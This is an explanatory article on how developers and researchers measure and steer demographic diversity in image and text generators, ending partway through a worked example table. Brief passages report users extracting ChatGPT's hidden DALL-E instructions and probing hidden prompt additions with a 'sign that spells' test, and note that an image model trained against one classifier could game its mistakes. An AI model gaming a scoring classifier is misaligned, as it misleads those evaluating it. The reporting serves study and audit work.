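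Measuring skin tone can also give a different picture of a model than measuring race. In OpenAI's tests of individuals, 19% of the people 4o drew were labeled Black, but 12% had skin labeled dark and none had skin labeled very dark. If both counts cover the same pictures, at least about a third of the people labeled Black had medium or light skin. They would all count toward a racial target, which could be met without showing anyone with very dark skin.

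Mucher and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between measures. Of their three models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census on race but had the widest range of skin tones. A developer who used only one of these measures could rank it worst or best, depending on which they chose.

### Names and traits that can't be seen

Text doesn't show what people look like, so auditors often rely on names. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) asked language models to name people in various professions. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each name's nationality, ethnicity and region, and the researchers calculated the entropy of each of these three attributes.

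A name is weak evidence of a person's ethnicity. Many Asian, Black and white Americans have the surname Lee, and some people get their surnames through marriage or adoption. A labeler forced to pick one ethnicity for "Lee" hides this uncertainty. An auditor could instead divide each name among groups, so that a surname whose bearers are 60% white and 40% Black counts as 0.6 of a white person and 0.4 of a Black person. The total then reflects the uncertainty better, but it doesn't show what a reader imagines when the name appears in a story.

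When some stories leave a trait unstated, an auditor should report each group's share of all characters and its share of those whose trait is stated. For Finkley and colleagues' talking animals, reporting only the first share would hide the imbalance among the stories that aren't neutral, and reporting only the second would hide the neutral stories.

Software could count headscarves or wheelchairs as signs of religion or disability, but a model that put every disabled person in a wheelchair would score well on such a count. Detecting that fault requires measuring how similar the people within a group look. For traits that don't show in a face, a developer can instead count how often the rewritten prompts mention a disability or a religion, though this doesn't measure whether the images show those traits.

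### Combinations of traits

Counting one trait at a time can hide missing combinations. Suppose a set of 20 pictures has ten women and ten men, and ten white people and ten Black people. Gender and race both have an entropy of 1.0. But if all the women are white and all the men are Black, the set contains no Black women and no white men. Entropy calculated over the four combinations is only 0.5.

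*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) scores ten combinations of five races and two genders. The software estimates race and gender separately and multiplies the probabilities, so a face rated 80% likely to be Black and 90% likely to be female adds 0.72 to the score for Black women. The method trains an image model to do well on one classifier, and the model could improve its score by exploiting that classifier's mistakes, so the paper also reports results from two others.

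Measuring combinations of traits requires larger samples. Even if ten combinations are equally likely, a set of 20 pictures will leave out 1.2 of them on average. With 100 pictures, the chance of missing any given combination is close to zero, but each would have only about ten pictures, too few for a precise estimate of its share.

### What developers publish

In its 2025 report, OpenAI called gender entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs "key metrics" for its progress. Its later reports don't include them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 contain no demographic figures, although both give detailed results on forbidden content. For example, the newer card reports that 1.09% of prompts designed to produce such content got an unsafe image past the larger model's safeguards, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Readers can't tell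 from either card whether the newer models show more women than 4o's 21%.

Google has published even less. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialized teams evaluated "representation" but gives no results. The product page for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind's name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also mentions such evaluations. The model's card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), consists mostly of ratings from people who compared pictures side by side. It has no demographic figures, and neither do Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). All three Gemini cards advertise "historically accurate scenes" but report no test of who appears in them, although Gemini was criticized for its historical pictures in 2024.

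Outside audits fill some of the gap. Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Imagen 4, overrepresented white people more than the other two models they tested did, and that its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. But they designed the study to test their method rather than rate products, and they chose fast, inexpensive versions partly because of cost. Outsiders usually can't switch off a diversity instruction to see its effect. A developer can run the same prompts with and without the instruction and publish both results, but neither company's cards include that comparison.

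## Instructing image generators

An instruction to depict a range of people can come from the user, from text the operator adds to the prompt, or from a language model that rewrites the prompt. Users have the most control over the words they type themselves.

### Phrases that users add

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, tested *ethical interventions*, phrases that state a principle without describing anyone. For example, they added "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender" to a request for a photo of a doctor. They wanted to know whether a model would respond to general advice without being told to draw a woman. As a control, they also tried moral statements unrelated to gender or skin color, such as "if honesty is the best policy".

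The researchers wrote 246 prompts about professions, things people wear, and weddings. They made nine pictures per prompt with each of three early models. For each profession, they took the gap between the number of men, m, and the number of women, w. They added up the gaps and divided by the total number of people:

score = Σ|m − w| / Σ(m + w)

The table gives the scores for professions, where 0 means that every profession had equal numbers of women and men, and 1 means that each profession had only one gender. The labels come from CLIP, a program that matches pictures to text. CLIP's gender labels matched those of human raters 78% to 85% of the time.

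| Phrase added | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a … irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a …" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The "irrespective" phrase improved the balance on all three models. But on DALL·E-mini, the control sentence about compassion worked better than either phrase about gender, so some of the change may come from adding almost any words to a short prompt. Both gender phrases clearly beat both controls only on Stable Diffusion. The clearest effect was on weddings, where adding "from diverse cultures" cut Stable Diffusion's score for Western against non-Western scenes from 0.92 to 0.33, while the controls left it at 0.82 or above.

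Like entropy, the score doesn't measure which group appears more often, so it can also hide overcorrection. With the gender phrase, Stable Diffusion drew more female police officers than male ones, and DALL·E-mini drew mostly men when asked for a person wearing makeup.

The paper's ratings for professions don't support its abstract's claim that image quality was preserved. Human raters accepted an average of 8.5 of Stable Diffusion's nine pictures without an added phrase, 3 with the gender phrase, and 3.5 with a similar phrase about skin color. For DALL·E-mini, the average fell from 8.5 to 5.5 and 5, respectively. Stable Diffusion also tended to put several people into one picture, and the score left out pictures that raters couldn't label.

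When Bansal and colleagues removed "irrespective of their gender" from the longer phrase, DALL·E-mini went back to producing male police officers and women in makeup. Those words therefore seem to have caused the difference, although they appeared together only once in the training captions the researchers searched. The researchers could not explain this and did not recommend the phrases as a practical remedy.

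Later results give little reason to use such phrases. They made the distribution of skin tones less even in *Who Defines Fairness?* and historical pictures less accurate in tests by Wan and colleagues. Neither test used an image model from 2025 or 2026, so the phrases might work better on current products. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) made FLUX's pictures of people in various jobs more diverse by adjusting the numerical form of the prompt instead of its wording.

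A plainer request did help on DALL-E 3. In spring 2024, Baum and Villasenor found that adding "diverse and representative" to prompts made the people in its images more varied, though they gave no counts (*Rendering misrepresentation*, Brookings Institution commentary, 2024). Users who want a particular mix can avoid the uncertainty by describing each person.

### Words the operator adds unseen

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI applied it when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

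OpenAI's evidence was one figure from an internal evaluation, in which users were "12x more likely" to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This measures what users said about the images, not the share of any group in them. OpenAI did not publish the number of users, the prompts or the starting rate. If the figure compares two percentages, at most 8.3% of users said yes before the change, because twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%. The increase could have been from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%.

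Users worked out the method almost at once. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes a test that Andy Baio posted on Twitter on the day of the announcement. Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL-E 2 returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The obvious explanation was that OpenAI had added these words to the end of the prompt, where they became the text for the sign.

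Others got similar results. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for pixel art of a person holding a text sign "that says" and got a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". A similar prompt for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". Berkeley researcher Jamie Simon told the magazine that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt.

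An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". In other words, OpenAI used the world's population as its target mix and drew from it at random for each picture.

The sign test works only if the operator puts the extra words at the end of the prompt, so it would miss words inserted in the middle.

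Offert and Phan acknowledge that the pictures became more evenly distributed by gender and race, but they object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". Sandra Wachter of Oxford similarly called the change "a sticking plaster". Attaching words is practical, since it requires no retraining and an operator can reverse it in minutes. But in the sign pictures, a user who wanted a blank sign, or had forgotten to finish the sentence, got a racial label instead.

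### Rewriting the whole prompt

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI moved the addition into prompt rewriting. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, read the user's request and wrote the description that DALL-E 3 used to generate the image.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the reason for including demographic details. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. (The skew toward women evidently depended on what those users asked for, since OpenAI's later test of DALL-E 3 produced far more men.) OpenAI responded by tuning the instructions for the rewriting step, which was meant to work as follows:

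1. ChatGPT checks whether the request leaves open who the people are.
2. If it does, ChatGPT adds details such as each person's descent and gender.
3. ChatGPT sends the new description to DALL-E 3.

A request for "a portrait of a veterinarian", for example, became several different scenes, each with its own description of the veterinarian.

Users soon extracted the instructions. Willison (2023) reproduced the text independently in *Now add a walrus*, so ChatGPT probably had not invented it. By default, ChatGPT had to write four descriptions that differed as much as possible. For every image with people, it had to state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms". People in the same occupation should not all have the same gender or race. ChatGPT could use "various" or "diverse" only for groups of more than three, and it was not allowed to change the number of people requested.

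The demand for direct terms makes sense, because a term like "a Black woman" specifies whom to draw, whereas "diverse" can't describe one person. However, the rule covered all images with people, while the system card describes rewriting only vague prompts. To leave a specific request unchanged, ChatGPT had to rely on general instructions about the user's intent and choices "grounded in reality". The rule had no exception for historical scenes, although it did protect memes and the origins of fictional characters.

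By December 2023 the wording had changed. In a post for Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, Conitzer and Leben quote a version that instructed ChatGPT to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability", giving Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples. Since Caucasian and White normally mean the same thing, equal odds over these six labels would make a third of the people white and a sixth Hispanic. The examples also omitted East Asians. Language models are poor at drawing at random from stated odds, so the actual mix may have differed from these proportions.

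A month later, Conitzer found that the rule was gone. OpenAI gave no reason. This happened before Google paused Gemini's image generation of people in February 2024, so the Gemini controversy can't explain the change.

### The setup OpenAI chose

OpenAI tested six versions of the rewriting process before release. It compared an untuned system prompt with one tuned to vary the people depicted, and tried each alone and with a second language model that revised the description again. Each version's score is its average accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behavior.

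| System prompt | No second step | Second step by GPT-4 | Second step by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, which used a tuned system prompt and no second step. It cited trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. A second step would require another call to a language model before image generation could start, so every user would wait longer, even for pictures without people.

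The chosen setup gained 3.2 of the 16.3 points between the worst version and the best. Adding a second step without tuning would have gained more than 10 points. A smaller model trained for the task did slightly better than GPT-4 when the system prompt was tuned, which suggests that the second step didn't need the most expensive model.

OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 does not mean that 64% of pictures were right. They also appear to rate the rewritten prompts, not the pictures. Even when a prompt correctly specifies a Black woman, the image model can still draw someone else or draw her in a stereotyped way. The table therefore shows how much prompt quality OpenAI gave up, but not how much less varied its pictures became.

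### Where rewriting goes wrong

A word that describes one person in a prompt can also change how other people and the scenery look. OpenAI demonstrated this with a prompt for a concert with a female violinist and a male guitarist, which specified the man's descent but not the woman's. Describing him as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African did not change her appearance in the same way. Adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man.

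These are single examples, so they don't show how often descriptors spread or why "Asian" spread and "African" didn't. But they explain why an instruction might require a description of each person, since a person with no description can pick up descriptors meant for the others. However, describing everyone separately encourages the language model to give each person a different background, as in the picture of Kate and her friends making pizza. A developer can avoid both problems by putting one person in each picture and varying the people between pictures.

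Rewriting can also add people to scenes that had none. In OpenAI's example, the original prompt described a palace built of golden potatoes, with tiny potato kings. The rewritten prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles alongside the potato citizens. OpenAI reported such errors especially in early versions. The later system prompt instructed ChatGPT to adjust only descriptions of humans, which would rule out assigning ethnicities to the potato characters but not necessarily adding humans to the scene.

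In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor found that small changes in wording determined whether the rewritten prompt sent to DALL-E 3 included a request for varied people. For "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt began with "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but for "rich people", it described elegant men and women in a ballroom and did not mention diversity. Ten pictures from the shorter prompt showed little ethnic variety. With "a group of", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety, and few of the people appeared to have Asian ancestry.

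The two researchers concluded that certain words triggered a "diversity filter". The pattern might have come from the 2023 instructions, which allowed the word "diverse" only for larger groups. But by January 2024, Conitzer had found that the diversity rule was missing from ChatGPT. Another version of the instructions may still have been in use elsewhere. In *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user pointed out that ChatGPT's instructions differed slightly from another version quoted there. Or the language model may have tended to add "diverse" even without a rule.

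Rewriting did not help in this way when the prompt was for one person. Baum and Villasenor asked 20 times for "a successful person", and every picture showed a young white man in business clothes. None of the 20 rewritten prompts gave an ethnicity, gender or age, which left those traits to the image model's defaults. The rewritten prompts did add tailored suits and city offices, which narrowed the idea of success. Rewriting can add cultural stereotypes in the same way. The missing details fit Conitzer's report that OpenAI had dropped its October 2023 instructions, which would have required a descent and gender each time.

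Automatic prompt rewriting can also get in the way by adding detail when users already know what they want. Popular AI describes a study, summarized by Microsoft Research in 2024, in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture. DALL-E 3 did better at this than DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of its advantage. The study wasn't about diversity instructions.

### What users can see and switch off now

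In October 2023, ChatGPT users could click on a picture to read the prompt used to generate it. The controls OpenAI currently offers developers depend on how the developers access the image model.

When a developer has a chat model call the image generator as a tool, the chat model automatically revises the prompt, according to OpenAI's documentation. The developer can read the result in a field called `revised_prompt`. In the documentation's example, the revised version of a request for a cat hugging an otter adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". The listed options control things like the picture's size, quality and background, but none of them turns revision off. People who use an app built this way will see the revised prompt only if the developer chooses to display it.

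Developers can also bypass the chat model by sending a prompt directly to the image model through what OpenAI's *Image generation* guide calls the Image API. The prompt may still be changed, because the reference page for that route, OpenAI's *Images*, also lists an optional `revised_prompt` field. A developer who needs exact wording should check whether the response includes a value for that field.

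Newer models do more planning of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a "complexity" setting, "high" by default, that controls how much the model plans before it draws. In OpenAI's example of a football team celebrating a win, changing the setting altered the trophy, the shirts and the position of a banner. OpenAI doesn't say whether planning also affects who appears. The guide's advice on describing people covers framing, gaze and actions, and it suggests naming the place and date for historical scenes.

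None of these pages mentions a diversity instruction, so a developer can find out that a word was added, but not whether the chat model was following a rule or making the prompt more vivid. Asking the chatbot won't settle this because, as Popular AI warns, its explanation may be wrong.

An auditor could partly test this by sending the same prompts through the chat model and directly to the same image model. The difference in who appears would measure the effect of rewriting as a whole, including any diversity instruction. The effect matters because people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

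### An instruction for eight images

Suppose an American school district wants eight pictures of chemistry teachers for a recruitment page, and has chosen equal shares of women and men and of four racial groups. That makes eight combinations, one for each picture. The district could write:

> Make eight separate photographs, each showing a different high school chemistry teacher alone. Follow the list below, one entry per picture. Each teacher is doing the task listed and looking at the work, not at the camera. Use a similar modern American classroom, lighting and framing throughout. If you rewrite this request, keep every detail about the teacher and do not add people.

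| Picture | Teacher | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black woman, about 60, medium brown skin | Heating a flask |
| 2 | White man, about 30, fair skin | Writing an equation on the board |
| 3 | South Asian woman, about 30, dark brown skin | Writing an equation on the board |
| 4 | Latino man, about 60, light brown skin | Heating a flask |
| 5 | White woman, about 45, olive skin | Measuring a liquid |
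| 6 | Black man, about 35, very dark skin | Measuring a liquid |
| 7 | Latina woman, about 35, dark brown skin | Setting out glassware |
| 8 | East Asian man, about 45, light skin | Setting out glassware |

**"One teacher in each picture and nobody else"** prevents the generator from applying a teacher's descriptors to someone else. It also rules out students, whose sex and race the list doesn't specify, and makes the result easy to check.

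**"Follow the list below."** The list works as a quota, so the model doesn't have to choose at random or interpret a word such as "diverse". A district that wanted the images to match the actual demographics of the teaching workforce would change only the list.

Women and men have the same four ages, and each racial group has one person under 40 and one over 40, so that age isn't tied to sex or race. The two people in each group also have different skin tones, because an image model may otherwise give nearly the same skin tone to everyone it draws as "Black".

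ChatGPT's thinking mode can make up to eight images in one pass and keep the characters consistent, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. That helps with a comic strip, but in a set of pictures of different teachers, it could give several of them the same face. To avoid this, the user can add "These are eight different people" to the prompt.

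Image models have shown men working and women posing for the camera. The prompt therefore has one woman and one man share each task, and the instruction "Doing the task listed and looking at the work" applies to both.

The prompt includes **"Use a similar modern American classroom"** because a word about ancestry can change the background, as "Japanese" did in the park. Without this clause, the East Asian teacher might appear in a classroom that looks like it's in another country.

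The prompt includes the clause "If you rewrite this request" because the chat model will probably revise the prompt anyway and should preserve the parts that matter. The model may not comply, so a developer can compare `revised_prompt` with the list before looking at the pictures.

A developer who uses the Image API should change "eight separate photographs" to "a photograph" and send eight requests, each with the shared wording and one entry from the list. The API's `n` setting can return several pictures at once, but all from the same prompt. Separate requests also keep one teacher's description out of the prompt for the next, though the classrooms may match less closely.

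The district should check each picture in the finished set against the list. If the fourth teacher comes out as a woman, it should remake only that picture, because a new set could introduce mistakes in the other seven.

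## Instructing text models to vary the people they name and invent

A user can ask a language model to name real people ("Can you name some CEOs?") or to invent them ("Write a story about a CEO"). A diversity instruction can widen the range of people in both answers, but a list of real people must also be accurate. Each person must exist and have done the job, so no instruction can make an accurate list of US presidents half women. An invented character can't be inaccurate in this way because, as *Who Should Be Generated?* points out, it has no true demographic identity.

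Widening a list of real people depends mostly on the information the model has, while inventing varied characters depends on how it selects among acceptable options.

### Draft, critique, rewrite and vote

An early method for lists of real people came from Google. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, called it collective-critique and self-voting. It uses one model for every step:

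1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The model criticizes its own answer, saying how it lacks diversity and how to improve it. It does this five times.
3. The model receives all the critiques as a list and rewrites the answer, again five times.
4. The model compares the rewrites and votes for the one that is most diverse and best answers the question.

The basic version needs no examples and doesn't tell the model which groups to include. The researchers tested it on Flan-PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters, using questions about 105 professions. They used a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things, to look up the gender and ethnicity of the people the model named. They calculated the entropy of each answer and averaged the results. The scores are in bits, so an answer split evenly between two ethnic groups scores 1, and one split evenly among four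 scores 2.

An answer that named nobody, such as "Yes", scored zero. Only 26% of Flan-PaLM's ordinary answers named someone, so most of the zeros may have had nothing to do with ethnicity. The last column of the table gives the average score for answers that named someone, calculated by dividing the overall average by the share of answers that did so.

| Method | Ethnicity entropy, all answers | Answers that named anyone | Ethnicity entropy, those answers only |
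|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.04 | 26% | 0.15 |
| Plain instruction to have diversity | 0.10 | 24% | 0.42 |
| Five sample answers | 0.77 | 80% | 0.96 |
| Critique and vote | 0.76 | 93% | 0.82 |
| Critique and vote, with five examples | 1.08 | 96% | 1.13 |

In the published averages, the critique-and-voting method scored more than seven times as high as the plain instruction. Among answers that named anyone, it scored about twice as high. Part of its gain therefore came from getting the model to answer at all, and the plain instruction was more useful than those averages suggest. The figures for answers that named someone are rough, because the published averages have only two decimals and the model may have answered different questions under each method.

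Human raters found the new method's answers more diverse than the ordinary ones in 89.5% of ratings. But this comparison has the same flaw, since most of the ordinary answers didn't name anyone.

Five sample answers did as well as the whole critique procedure on ethnicity, but worse when the request named a group. Lahoti and colleagues asked for people such as "female musicians", where a good answer includes only women and varies their ethnicity. The two versions of critique and voting came closest to this. The plain instruction kept to women but added little ethnic variety. The sample answers led the model to depart from the request most often, probably because it copied their mix of men and women without checking whether the user had specified a gender.

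Pooling several critiques produced most of the improvement, and voting added a little more. The procedure takes a lot of computation, because one answer requires 16 generations if the model critiques, rewrites and votes five times each. A developer with a newer model could reasonably start with one critique and one rewrite, and add further steps only if they measurably help.

### More variety without false names

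The automated scores of Lahoti and colleagues did not measure whether the people named had the job. Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) counted errors as well as variety in *Growing a Tail*. Between July 2023 and February 2024, they asked eight language models ten times each to name three influential people from the nineteenth century. Most models repeatedly named Charles Darwin, Karl Marx and Abraham Lincoln. Six of the models averaged 4.3 different people in 30 answers. Ten users of X who answered the same question without help named 25 different people in 28 valid answers.

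Adding "Answer from diverse perspectives" after the question raised the six models' average to 6.7 people, and the share of women from 17% to 25%. Raising the temperature as well brought these figures to 13.3 people and 30% women. Errors, such as placing Shakespeare in the nineteenth century, did not increase substantially. But the phrase did little to raise the share of people from outside the West. In the other two models, which the researchers used through chat websites, that share rose from zero to 2% or 3%.

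A model can answer these questions with the names of many famous people. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* shows that a model is more likely to give false names when it has to name people it knows less well. In the paper's method, the developer writes a version of the request for each of several languages, adds a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", and translates it into that language. The model answers each version separately, and the developer then translates the answers into English and combines them.

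The researchers used English, Chinese and Japanese, and took their questions from Lahoti and colleagues' test. With ordinary English prompts, GPT-4o's average entropy for nationality, ethnicity and region was 0.315 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "Please try to be as diverse as possible" raised it to 0.370, while the multilingual method raised it to 0.415. The multilingual method's lead over the best rival technique was statistically significant for the three other models tested, but not for GPT-4o.

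The researchers also had people search online for 105 of the Chinese names from each version of the method. When the request was in Chinese, 92 of the names belonged to someone in the right profession. When the request was in English with the same cue, 77 did, so about a quarter of the entries were apparently false. Adding a name, a birthplace and a favorite food to the cue raised the figures to 97 in Chinese and 85 in English. Some of the names that failed the check may belong to real people with little presence online, but that would affect both languages.

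The choice of languages also partly determines which people are named. Adding Chinese and Japanese should bring in more people from East Asia, but there is no reason to expect more Nigerians or more women. Even the best version got about one name in thirteen wrong, so a developer who wants a varied list of real people should ask for extra names, look each one up, and drop any that are wrong.

### Why equal odds come out unequal

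Invented characters need no lookup, but telling the model to choose each character's sex or race with equal odds usually fails when every character comes from a separate request. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. When asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time.

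A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and ordinary software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. To simulate a fair coin flip, the model would need to give "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities, but instruction tuning tends to make one answer much more likely. The model also can't compensate for its earlier answers, because a new conversation contains no record of them. Asking it to work through a sampling procedure step by step doesn't help much, since the procedure itself needs a random number.

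Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash chose 42 in 91%. GPT-5.4 did much better, choosing 59 different numbers and none more than 11% of the time, but its fair coin flips still split about 70 to 30. If a model treats a character's sex like a coin flip, the instruction "choose women and men with equal odds" could make 70% of the characters in GPT-5.4's stories the same sex, and 100% in Claude's.

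Further training can reduce the problem. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best remedy that needed no training removed only 19% of the model's error on such tasks. The researchers then had the model answer each prompt many times and rewarded each answer by

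reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 50% women and 80% of the other stories are about men. A story about a man would score 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6, and one about a woman would score +0.6. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%, much closer to its target but still eight times too high. Only people who can retrain the model can use this method.

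Developers who can't retrain a model can vary the wording of the request. Jang and colleagues put open-ended questions to four open models, asking for details such as a person's occupation or home city. Using one of ten paraphrases for each call made the answers considerably more varied on average, while changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. However, the developer can't tell in advance what mix of answers paraphrasing will produce.

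### Several characters in one answer

Models do much better when they write all the characters in one answer, because the earlier characters are in the context when they write the next one. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of different lengths and measured the total variation distance between the shares in the pooled items and the requested shares (0 is a perfect match).

| Requested shares | 1 item | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
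|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, equal | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five options, equal | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Five options, unequal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Here too, the model builds a list with the right proportions instead of drawing at random, and it puts the items in nearly the same order every time. A service that asks for ten characters and always uses the first will therefore keep getting the same kind of person. It should use the whole list or have ordinary software pick from it at random.

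Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks the model for a list of responses and the probability of each. The standard prompt asks for five responses, and a variant asks only for unusual ones, each with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues argue that each form of request has its own most typical answer. For "tell me a joke" it is the most typical joke, for "tell me five jokes" it is a list of related jokes, and for a request for jokes with probabilities it is something close to the full range the model learned before post-training.

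In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, and more capable models benefited more. It did not reduce factual accuracy. But those scores measure differences in meaning, not which people appear. The method also aims to recover the variety of the training text, which may itself show few female engineers, so a developer who wants a different mix of people still has to specify it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states this way, the probabilities closely followed how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

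Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asked for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain list and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers at once. Stated probabilities are more useful when software needs them to make a choice. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that when models described how a population would behave, their stated distributions tended to be more accurate than those built from repeated single answers.

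Mozo Quesada and colleagues used the probabilities in this way to stop characters' names from repeating. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. Software picks a set and fills it in. This reduced the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. In the strictest version, the software also keeps a running count and, if it can, rejects any name already given to 2% or more of the characters. The chance of a shared name then fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, but the model generated 3.3 times as much text.

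Simpler instructions did worse. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names slightly increased repetition in 13 of the 20 models tested, though the average change could be due to chance. Banning each model's 20 most-used names helped, but the models then repeated other names, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma. The ban also reduced the share of English first names that appear in official US records from 52% to 20%. Turning on a model's reasoning mode did not help.

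None of these figures shows which groups the characters belong to, since the characters in a thousand stories could each have a different name and still all be men.

### Drawing the traits outside the model

The most reliable way to reach a target mix is to decide each character's traits before the model starts writing. If the model picks them, the characters can differ greatly from any real population. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), several models invented people from answers to personality tests alone. None of the models produced a Muslim or a Jew, and GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), models invented workers in 41 US occupations. For three of the four models, average race entropy within an occupation (higher means more varied) was between 0.62 and 0.83, compared with 1.31 in official statistics.

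Requiring a model to state each character's traits isn't enough to make its characters representative of the population. *Who Should Be Generated?* tested prompts that told six models to give every character a gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, but let the models choose which ones. The resulting mix of characters differed from the local population by 0.51 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is a match and 1 is no overlap.

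Researchers who need many invented people now often use census data instead. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), software draws a profile with an age, sex, education, job and income, and a language model then adds personal details.

The software has to account for correlations between traits. Suppose 20% of a town's adults are over 65 and 10% are students. Drawing age and occupation separately would make 2% of the characters students over 65, although the town may have hardly any. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) notes that census tables usually give each trait's shares separately, which hides these correlations. It therefore draws age, sex, race and state from tables that count them in combination. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) draws traits in sequence. Gender follows fixed shares (50.5%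 female, 47.2% male and 2.3% other), and education then depends on the person's age, gender and race.

Names can also come from outside the model. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, a collection that combines Census tables with data on how common names are. Using these names should keep the model from overusing names like Elara, and it gives the model a name that fits the rest of the profile.

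An outside draw controls only the traits it includes. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 invented people from 177 countries. Gender is close to balanced because the researchers fixed it in advance, but the people in the bank are younger, better educated and more at ease with computers than a real population. A developer who cares about a trait has to include it in the draw or check it afterwards.

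### Ten callers for a training exercise

Suppose an American bank is training help-line staff and needs ten fictional customers, each with a different problem. The simplest prompt would be:

> Write short profiles of ten customers who call a bank's help line, each with a different problem. Make the customers diverse.

A current model will probably return a visibly mixed group, because all ten customers are in one answer. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models almost exactly matched the shares stated in a prompt when they listed 20 items. But "diverse" doesn't specify any shares, so the mix depends on the model. Some recent models already invent more women than men for certain jobs, so the bank can't assume that adding "diverse" will correct a shortage of women.

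The instruction also does little to vary the people between answers. If the bank runs the prompt again for every new class, it may get nearly the same ten people in the same order. None of the studies described here gave a leading 2026 model a plain diversity instruction and counted the people it invented, so the size of the effect is unknown.

That may be good enough for one class, but a bank that will use the exercise for years should draw the traits itself. Suppose it chooses equal numbers of women and men, two people from each of five age bands, and the racial mix of US workers. Fixed counts, rounded as in the pilot example, give eight white customers, one Black customer and one Asian customer. Two of the ten are Hispanic. The "other" group first appears in the second set.

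Software then shuffles the traits and deals them out to the ten problems. One possible result is:

| Problem | Customer |
|---|---|
| Lost card | White man, 67 |
| Disputed payment | Black woman, 34 |
| Missed loan payment | White woman, 52 |
| Locked out of the app | White Hispanic man, 23 |
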